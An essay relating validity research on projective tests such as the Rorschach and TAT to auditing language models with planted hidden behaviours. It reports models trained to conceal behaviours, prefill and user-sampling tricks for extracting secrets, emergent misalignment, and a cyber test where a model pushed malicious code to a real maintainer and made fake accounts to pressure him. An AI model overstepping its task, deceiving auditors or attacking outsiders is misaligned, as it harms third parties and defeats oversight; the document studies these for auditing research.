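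In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams objected that the 2000 review would leave readers thinking projective tests have no scientific credibility. They pointed to four decades of research on motives for achievement, power and intimacy. People who score high in achievement motivation prefer moderate risks and do well in business, while those who score high in power motivation hold more elected offices and get into more arguments. People high in intimacy motivation have more friendly conversations in daily life. In a 1995 study by Woike, implicit motives were associated with memories of emotional experiences, and self-attributed motives with memories of routine events that matched people's descriptions of themselves.

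In their reply, printed with the letter, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb note that they had listed the achievement score as a supported measure, but they object that correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 are low. The two sides are partly answering different questions. With a reliability of 0.37, a correlation of 0.22 between stories and income would correspond to about 0.36 between the underlying motive and income, which is a substantial finding for a theory of motivation. But someone deciding whom to hire has only the noisy score, which still correlates with income at 0.22.

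Most clinicians who used the TAT did not score motives. In a survey of nearly 100 psychologists in juvenile and family courts, only 3 percent used any standard scoring system. The favourable research is little evidence that the impressions the others formed were accurate.

### From one average to 65 scores

Researchers first argued about the Rorschach's average validity. In 1998 Garb, Florio and Grove reanalysed an older set of studies in *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory*, and concluded that the MMPI explained 23 to 30 percent of the variance and the Rorschach only 8 to 13 percent. In 1999 Hiller, Rosenthal and colleagues combined published studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between Rorschach scores and what they were supposed to indicate, almost the same as the MMPI's 0.30.

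Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.48 to 0.55 for the MMPI and 0.28 to 0.36 for the Rorschach. The two teams agreed quite closely about the Rorschach and differed mainly on how good the MMPI is.

But the average is of little use to an examiner, who needs to know how valid particular scores are. In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), Joni Mihura and three colleagues examined the peer-reviewed evidence for each of the Comprehensive System's 65 main variables. The average correlation was 0.27 with outside evidence, such as diagnoses or other people's ratings, and 0.08 with what people said about themselves.

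The team rated support as excellent for 13 variables, good for 17, modest for 10, and little or none for 13. They found no relevant studies for another 12. To count as excellent, a variable needed a correlation of at least 0.33, and it had to take more than 50 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn the result. Measures of thinking and perception did best. The team describe their results as less positive than those in the test's own manual. Mihura, Bombel and colleagues later used the manual as a case study of why each score needs a formal review, in *Why We Need a Formal Systematic Approach to Validating Psychological Tests*.

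This partly changed the critics' minds. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and two colleagues found "compelling evidence" that four groups of cognitive scores are related to disordered thinking and cognitive impairment, and endorsed using them in some settings. They also withdrew an earlier call for psychologists to stop using the Rorschach in practice.

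The critics still suspected that publication bias had inflated the results for four other variables. They repeated the analyses with unpublished dissertations included and got lower correlations. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, replied that the critics had made errors in their data, missed studies and relied on poor-quality dissertations. Mihura's group said its own statistical checks had found no publication bias.

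Neither side's argument settles the matter. Badly run studies usually produce weaker correlations, so adding them could lower an average even if journals had suppressed nothing. But Mihura's team had reviewed only peer-reviewed research, and statistical checks on published studies give only indirect evidence about unpublished ones. To settle it, someone would have to find the unpublished studies and judge their quality without knowing their results. Until then, the evidence for the cognitive scores is safer because both sides accept it.

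Later reviews have mostly come from people who favour the test. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* says that recent meta-analyses have refuted the claim that the Rorschach "is invalid". This is fair for the test as a whole, but 25 of the 65 variables had little or no support, or had no relevant studies. A 2022 review by a team that deliberately included people with different attitudes to the test found that its scores are about as valid overall as the MMPI's. De Ruiter and colleagues, from the same team, add that individual studies have now found scores in the newer Rorschach Performance Assessment System that improve on questionnaires. One of these colleagues, Gregory Meyer, helped to develop that system.

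Defenders of the Rorschach see its correlation of 0.08 with self-reports as a strength, because a test that duplicated a questionnaire could add nothing to it. The low correlation leaves room for the Rorschach to add information but doesn't show that it does, since random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated with self-reports. In data that Meyer published in 2000, the MMPI, a self-report questionnaire, had a correlation of 0.33 with diagnoses of depression. Adding a second test with the Rorschach's average validity of 0.27, and a correlation of only 0.08 with the MMPI, would raise this to about 0.41. Adding the Rorschach's Depression Index raised it to 0.35.

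Evidence for other projective tests is still often missing. *Projective in Time*, a 2025 review of storytelling and drawing tests for children and adolescents, found 25 studies published between 2010 and 2024 that met its standards. Thirteen of them neither reported data on the test's reliability or validity nor cited earlier research that did.

### Answers that display the thing measured

Most of the best-supported scores count instances of the problem being assessed, such as illogical reasoning about a blot or reports of objects that don't fit its outlines. The scores with the worst record, such as those that treat shading as a sign of anxiety or large eyes as a sign of suspicion, rely on a supposed symbolic or associative link to the trait.

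Part of this contrast may have other causes. Schizophrenia is severe, so almost any test can detect it more easily than a mild tendency to worry. Scores for thinking and perception are also based on every answer in the record, while many symbolic signs appear once or not at all. Lilienfeld and colleagues observe that most of the better projective measures combine many items, which averages out chance errors. This would explain why clinicians can learn something from the overall quality of a drawing but not from the eyes alone.

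Several successful scores also don't fit the pattern. The Oral Dependency Scale, for example, counts images of food, mouths and people being looked after, based on the psychoanalytic theory that dependence goes back to being fed as a baby. Mentioning food is not an instance of dependence, yet the scale is related to dependent behaviour. Some of its other images, such as people who are helpless or begging, are closer to the trait itself and may account for much of that relationship.

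The Prognostic Rating Scale combines scores for movement, colour and shading with a score for how well the answers fit the blots, and it predicts a later outcome. Only the score for fit is plainly a sample of how someone perceives things. Much of the research on the scale is poor, but independent researchers have replicated the finding that it improves predictions made from other tests. A score can evidently work as a sign rather than a sample if someone has checked it against the outcome.

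Jane Loevinger designed the Washington University Sentence Completion Test to measure how maturely people think about themselves, other people and rules. Over many rounds, her team drafted scoring instructions, tried them on earlier samples, revised them and tested them on new people. Delinquents score lower on the test's 36 sentence openings, and people who adapt well to divorce score higher. Scores also predict how long psychiatric patients stay in hospital, even after accounting for intelligence test scores. The completions are partly samples of mature or immature thinking, but the length of a hospital stay is very different from how someone finishes a sentence. Lilienfeld and colleagues call it arguably the most extensively validated projective test, although clinicians rarely use it.

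An answer can also resemble a trait without predicting it. In a 1954 study of 29 delinquent boys, those who told more aggressive TAT stories also behaved more aggressively, but two later studies did not replicate this. In another study, depressed people told stories that were, if anything, slightly more cheerful than other people's. Patients with antisocial personality disorder did not score significantly lower than patients with other personality disorders on the TAT's scale for moral standards.

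These failures suggest a narrower version of the rule. When a person reasons illogically about an inkblot, the response is a sample of their illogical reasoning. A story about a murder is a sample only of the person's storytelling, so any link to their conduct needs separate evidence, as it does for a symbolic sign.

Some tests that psychologists do not usually call projective also use ambiguous prompts. Kenneth Dodge and colleagues showed children videos in which one child ruins another's toys by stepping on them, and it is unclear whether this was an accident. Children who said "He meant to do it" were more likely to be aggressive in real life. The videos were ambiguous only about the other child's intentions, and the children had to make the same kind of judgment that can start a playground fight.

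## Trials on models with deliberately planted behaviours

When psychologists check a test against other evidence about a person, such as a clinic's diagnosis, that evidence may be wrong. They also can't make a child aggressive to find out whether a set of pictures detects aggression. Researchers can do something close to this with language models by training a behaviour into a model. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and compare the investigator's answer with what was trained. Researchers call models made for this purpose "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

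### Fifty-six models with something to find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) taught versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional chatbot called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, affect most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. One version leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

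The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. Training on these descriptions alone was enough to produce the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made it too easy for the investigator to find. So the team collected prompts that drew out confessions and used them to train the models not to confess, again in two ways. In the milder version, the models learned to imitate replies with the confession removed. In the stricter version, they were also trained to avoid the original confessions, and they confessed less often afterwards. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them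 and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models. In scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, every model showed it more than the original Llama did.

The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

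At least one of ten guesses could easily be right by chance, and the team does not report how often guesses about an untrained Llama would match one of the 14 behaviours. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the success rates.

### Open-ended tools and the prompts they need

Two of the tools come close to an ambiguous prompt. In text completion, the investigator leaves out the chat template, and the model continues the text as it would any other document. In user sampling, the investigator keeps the template but ends the prompt where the user's turn begins, so the model writes the user's next message. Investigators use both tools in the hope that training against confession mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant, and that text in another voice may still reveal what it learned. A third tool, prefilling, is more leading, because the investigator writes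 the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |

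The poor results in the second row are mostly due to the investigator not using the open-ended methods. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it, so those runs measured ordinary chat again.

In the last three rows, an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 different inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The investigator could add a hint about what to look for. This tool's success is consistent with the evidence on reliability, where several differently worded prompts were more useful than many repeats of one. The results support using large batches of varied prompts, but they are much weaker evidence of what one nearly empty prompt could reveal.

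### Documents and demonstrations

Text completion succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs on average, but its success rate differed greatly between models trained with documents and those trained with demonstrations. On models trained with documents, it succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent after the stricter one. Since all four groups had the same number of models and runs, the success rate on models trained with demonstrations must have averaged about 31 percent. On the demonstration-trained models that had the stricter training, none of the 12 extra tools beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

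This is probably because a model doing text completion continues a document, and these models had just been trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour. Models readily reproduce recent training material when the prompt gives them little other direction, as DFM Decoder did when it produced Danish text without a prompt. A model that learned from demonstrations has no such description to repeat, because it has only learned how to reply.

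A passage about PRISM-4 flattering its users is good evidence that the training text described it that way. It is weaker evidence that the model actually flatters users, since a model could also repeat a false news report about itself. In AuditBench the described behaviour was always real, so a false description could not mislead the investigator. Outside such a trial, an investigator would have to check the behaviour separately.

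It is unclear which group better resembles a commercial chatbot, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds of model. Ordinary assistant training seems closer to training with demonstrations, and the open-ended tools helped little with models trained that way.

These tools worked best on models that the team had trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, where it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. With user sampling and an auxiliary model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained with documents and 14 of 16 on one trained with demonstrations. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to pose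 as staff of different AI companies and compare the replies.

The success on the second of these models is a little surprising. During training with demonstrations, the model was graded only on the assistant's replies, so nobody had directly taught it to write such user messages. Perhaps the replies mentioned Anthropic often enough to make it a likely subject even when the model wrote as the user. The invented messages gave the investigator something to test, but the evidence for favouritism came from the follow-up, in which the feedback changed when the investigator changed the user's employer.

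### Evidence that did not lead to an answer

Before the main trial, the team checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. For text completion, they sampled 50 continuations of the word "Dear" and asked a judge model, which had been told the planted behaviour, whether each one pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these checks but did not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

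Part of the gap comes from hindsight, because an investigator can have the evidence but lack the right hypothesis. Someone who knows that a model cheats on programming tests will see the relevance of a signal about "competitive programming problem input/output format". An investigator who did not know this saw the signal and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators read this as an attempt to please the user and missed the behaviour.

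Extra material can also distract investigators from a good line of inquiry. With summaries from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through risky scenarios, investigators detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60, and overall success fell to 30.9 percent. Investigators who read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Psychologists who became less accurate after receiving projective results may have had a similar problem.

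The most harmful tool was honesty steering, which uses a steering vector taken from the difference between an honest and a deceptive reply. Success fell to 22.3 percent because the models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. A fault reported under steering is hard to interpret without knowing how a model without the fault would respond to the same steering.

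### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts instead of habits. One family of models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but refuses to reveal the instruction. The team confirmed that the models could use their secrets about as well as models without this training that had been told the secrets openly.

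A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. In the two best methods, the team started either the tested model's reply with a phrase like "My secret is:" or the user's next message as if the user were confirming a guess. Both methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. They did poorly on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked better.

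The result for gender is convincing because the team averaged over a "male" and a "female" model, so a prompt that always produced "female" would have scored only 50 percent. But these prompts are leading rather than ambiguous, because they presuppose a secret. A model without a secret would also have to complete the sentence "My secret is:" with something. Such prompts can recover a secret that an auditor already knows to exist, but they are much less suited to finding out whether there is one.

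As a control, Cywiński and colleagues also applied the methods that read internal activity to an untrained model. The guesser usually did much better with readings from the trained model during ordinary conversations than with the text alone. Readings from the untrained model did not help and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, which untrained Llama could already partly decode. In the other two families, the useful signal therefore came from the planted secret and not from the reading method.

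### What reading the internals adds

If an investigator can examine a model's internals, the incremental validity of ambiguous prompts depends on whether they add information that more direct methods don't provide. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 models with planted beliefs, secrets or bad habits.

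Their method works as follows. They run the original model and the trained model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and record the activity in a middle layer for the first few tokens. At each position they subtract one model's activity from the other's and average the result:

average difference = mean of (trained model's activity − original model's activity)

They then translate this difference into words, or add it to the trained model's activity while it writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and adding the difference turned answers on other subjects into recipes. An investigator model, GPT-5, used this material to work out what the training had been about.

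| What the investigator had | Broad aim identified | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary answers and up to 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |
| Results from the internals, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Results from the internals and up to five prompts | 91% | 30% |

On these models, combining conversation with reading the internals worked much better than conversation alone, but only slightly better than reading the internals alone. In AuditBench, by contrast, the best prompting tools beat every tool that used the internals, though some of the internals-based tools improved on ordinary chat when the models had learned from documents.

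Several differences could explain this. Minder and colleagues always had the original model for comparison, while the tools in AuditBench worked on the trained model alone. Minder's investigator also had to write its own prompts, without the auxiliary model that helped so much in AuditBench, so prompting can probably do better than 39 percent. Outsiders who study a commercial chatbot have neither its internals nor its earlier versions, so they have to rely on prompting, whichever method works better.

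The 91 percent also depends heavily on how the models were trained. When every training example is about cake, a model's predictions can improve slightly if they always favour cake, and the method detects this constant bias. After Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated text as planted material, no investigator scored well on average. Even one unrelated text for every ten planted ones greatly weakened the signal, although some models then also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, which reported unrealistically good results from reading the models' internals because the team had not yet mixed ordinary conversations into the training data.

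### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that directly affect its answers to open questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had a judge model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Leading commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and the narrowly trained models averaged about 1.2 to 2.5. When asked who it was, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

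Another model had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography. Other researchers had reported that it adopts Hitler's identity, and it does often name him when asked "Who are you?" But it was just as likely to name him when the user asked "Who am I?" A tester who asked only the first question would have mistaken what was mostly a strong tendency to bring up Hitler for a persona. In a small trial, mixing in ordinary data restored consistency in models with a planted political slant, so planting a behaviour may not inevitably make a model inconsistent.

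Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that test models should keep their general abilities and normal writing style as well as show the planted behaviour. Some released models fail this badly. One set, trained to answer only yes or no, had partly lost the ability to explain its decisions. Such damage can make a planted behaviour look easier or harder to detect than it would otherwise be. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in 163 models and had an investigator look for them. Among models with a racial bias, those that kept more medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality showed fewer internal signs of it. These are correlations, but they suggest that auditors cannot correct for a damaged test model simply by adjusting its results up or down.

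In an early version of AuditBench, some models carried on past the end of their replies and invented the user's next message. The team traced this to an error in the data for the stricter training against confession, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Three of the corrected models kept about 95 percent of their ability to follow instructions. The episode shows that researchers who plant a behaviour can teach a model something they did not intend.

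A suitable control model helps to separate the planted behaviour from such side effects. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers made five models that misbehave only when the prompt suggests little oversight. For each one, they trained a control model on the same user prompts paired with good answers.

Other test models are harder to catch because their planted behaviour appears only in its intended context. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that different versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. How easily tools could identify the habit from a model's internals still varied enormously. One of the more realistic methods,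 which mixed the habit into the model's original training data, often made it harder to identify.

The trained models showed the planted habit in an average of only 0.14 percent of answers to unrelated prompts. At that rate, someone who reads 500 answers to prompts like "Write something" has about an even chance of seeing at least one example, and would then have to recognise it as more than an accident. An investigator that read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about most of these models. Open prompts can reveal habits that appear in all kinds of answers, such as flattery, but they are likely to miss a habit with a narrow trigger unless they happen to include that trigger.

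How realistic a test model needs to be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* prompted a discussion that separates worst-case models, which show how hard a problem could get, from models that need to behave realistically. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, argues for more natural models. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) aimed for a model whose hidden knowledge is hard to extract. They found that earlier test models often revealed what they were withholding after a few rounds of prompting or some further training on unrelated conversations. Their own model withholds software flaws that a weaker overseer would miss, and it kept withholding them under every prompting method they tried.

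Those methods did not include text completion or user sampling, so the result is no direct evidence against either. Finke and colleagues also knew which methods they would use against the model when they trained it to resist. When the model reasons about withholding a flaw, it treats withholding as a policy to follow and has no larger aim of its own. The model is a hard test, but it may not resemble a model that came to hide something without anyone planning it.

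Some models withhold information that no safety researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese open-weight models that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers about them. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they contain the information. User sampling had worked well on two of the three model families with planted secrets, but here it produced less honest answers than ordinary chat. One model usually wrote very short user messages that contained no facts, and the other completed the user's message and then gave the usual censored answer.

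Text completion did transfer, and was among the most effective methods on two Qwen models. It also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But the text to be completed was quite specific. It introduced a censored Chinese AI, gave the question and an evasive reply, then introduced a more objective AI that would answer differently, and stopped where that AI's answer should begin. Leaving out the chat template helped the models write in a voice other than the censored assistant's, but the prompt still specified the subject and the kind of answer wanted. Casademunt and colleagues could ask for the missing facts because they already knew what the models were hiding.

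## What open-ended answers say about a model's behaviour elsewhere

In trials with planted behaviours, an investigator succeeds by naming the behaviour that was trained into the model. A company about to let a model write its software wants to know how the model will behave when doing that. A sinister answer to an open-ended question could be a sign that the model might behave badly when writing software, or it could show only how the model answers open-ended questions.

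### Signs and samples

The psychologist Florence Goodenough distinguished signs from samples in her 1949 textbook *Mental Testing*. A typing test is a sample of what a typist does all day. The typist's answers to an inkblot test can only be a sign of how well they type, and someone would have to show that the two are correlated.

Paul Wernimont and John Campbell applied the distinction to hiring in *Signs, Samples, and Criteria* (1968). They thought psychologists relied too heavily on tests of general traits, and that watching applicants do tasks that resemble the job should predict performance better, because people tend to behave consistently in similar situations. They also expected these samples to reduce faking, since an applicant can claim on a questionnaire to be accurate but can't easily fake accuracy on a typing test.

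A model's account of how it would crush its rivals as ruler of the world is a sample of how it answers such questions, but at most a sign of what it would do with access to a company's servers. How closely a prompt resembles the situation of interest is a matter of degree, and it depends on more than the topic. A question about computer security shares a topic with a day of security work, but it involves no tools, obstacles or half-finished plan. In projective tests of people, too, the scores with the best record mostly count instances of the problem being assessed.

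### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

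Researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. After the same training, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o also served as the judge, rating each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. After removing incoherent answers, Betley and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 30 as misaligned. They told the judge that they were worried the model might be harmful and did not want to miss any harmful cases. That could bias a judge towards finding harm, but GPT-4o found none in the original model's answers under the same procedure.

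Three control datasets helped identify the cause. The first contained secure code. In the second, users had explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class. The third contained examples of compliance with harmful requests. Models trained on these datasets did not show similar hostility, so neither the code itself nor a general loss of restraint can explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent that the examples imply, which is malicious only when the user has not asked for the flaw.

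The 20 percent is an average over eight questions that the researchers selected. The model could have been hostile 20 percent of the time on every question, or 80 percent of the time on two questions and never on the other six. Either way, the average does not estimate how often the model would be hostile in ordinary use, where few people ask a chatbot what it would do as ruler of the world.

The required answer format also matters. The rate rose significantly when the team told the trained GPT-4o to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, or to write its answer as text inside a Python program. The Python format raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when they answered the original questions in plain English.

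The team found the same pattern with models trained to continue number sequences. The training sequences came from a model told to be "evil and misaligned", so they often contained numbers such as 666, though the team removed the instruction from the training data. Misaligned answers were most common when the question began with a list of numbers and asked for a short comma-separated reply, as in the training data. We would expect this from Wernimont and Campbell's argument, because behaviour learned in one situation carries over best to similar situations.

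A version without assistant training answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues placed the questions inside a web application that the model had to complete. This made it hard to tell whether an answer was a sample or a sign. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model might list kind policies and include a command that deletes every file on the computer. Betley and colleagues did not count such answers as emergent misalignment, because the answers only repeated the trained habit of writing dangerous code.

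### What the hostile answers predict

A hostile answer is a sign that something went wrong in training, but it does not show what. Other researchers have produced similar answers, at rates of up to 40 percent, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Someone who saw only the remark about enslaving humans would have no reason to check the model's code.

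Harmless answers to open-ended questions are also weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. After being trained to write insecure code, GPT-4o did so in more than four-fifths of cases but gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions only a fifth of the time. Betley and colleagues also trained models that are misaligned only when the prompt contains a particular word, which a set of open-ended questions could easily leave out.

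The answers also failed to predict how models respond to harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code made hostile remarks in their answers but usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but they did not show the same hostility when asked open questions.

Some evidence links open-ended answers to behaviour on other tests. The models trained on insecure code differed markedly from the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that records how often a model breaks ethical norms in social situations, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. They were also more willing to deceive. But these tests are also written exercises, and the team acknowledges that its measures of misalignment may not predict whether a model can cause harm in practice.

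*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a follow-up from Anthropic, studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training. The model became misaligned in other ways too, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, which produce the answers a tester would be most likely to read. But it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps.

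### Questionnaire scores and realistic tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared test scores with behaviour in 17 models. They gave each model three questionnaires designed for people and paired each questionnaire with a task that a user might request.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women |
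| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on everyday dilemmas |

To measure reliability, they counted how often a model kept its answer when they changed something that should not matter. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 American participants. Most models also kept at least three-quarters of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon after "Your answer". Reversing the order of the answer options lowered consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about what random choice among five or six options would produce.

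Scores on the questionnaires were related roughly as they are in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with open hostility to women. These results are weak evidence of a human-like pattern, because with 17 models a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and all three fall short. The link between sexism and racism could also come from training, since a model with more training against offensive statements would score low on both, however it behaved elsewhere.

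None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in the matching task. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and those for racism and sexism were negative, so models with more biased output tended to have lower bias scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against women applying for senior jobs. In the housing task, larger models in a family tended to favour white users more, even though they scored lower on the racism questionnaire.

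Unreliable answers cannot fully explain this, since random error does not systematically make a correlation negative. The tasks could be poor measures of the traits, since each trait had only one task and the team scored the letters by counting words from a list. Sixteen models are also too few to show how strong the negative relationship is, especially when several come from the same family. Still, the data show that a low score on these questionnaires is no reason to expect unbiased letters or housing advice.

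Jung and colleagues think that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not. They also suspect that multiple-choice answers reflect behaviour poorly, and suggest that open-ended questions might do better. Their study did not compare the two formats for the same trait, so it provides evidence against these questionnaires but little evidence about story pictures or vague prompts.

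The reference letters are open-ended answers. The model receives a request for a detailed letter for "Kelly, a 20 year old student" and has to invent nearly everything about her. The letter is a direct sample of how the model writes letters, so the tester doesn't have to interpret it as a symbol of a hidden attitude. An open prompt can therefore be a good test of behaviour if it sets the kind of task the tester cares about.

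### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

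Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks, models periodically replace their history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task. The model had the same information in both cases, and only what it had to do next differed.

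After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers find even this concerning, since a model should obey such an instruction every time. The drop from 100 to 12 percent shows that a direct prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than evidence from which it could have concluded that it shouldn't attack.

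Mythos 5 answered a question about harm, and nobody had asked whether it would attack, so it had not predicted its own behaviour wrongly. The mistake would be to infer that a model which recognises harm will avoid causing it. All seven models in this comparison consistently called the attack harmful when asked. Six of them often attacked anyway, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so nobody could have used the answers to rank the models by risk.

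The size of the gap depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the models. Models also sometimes concluded while working that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for this more often than the others. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to finish the task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm this. If they are right, part of the gap arises because the model reaches a different conclusion during a task than it does when questioned.

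Even a sample of the right behaviour can mislead if it comes from different circumstances. The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges with a similar temptation and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
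| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

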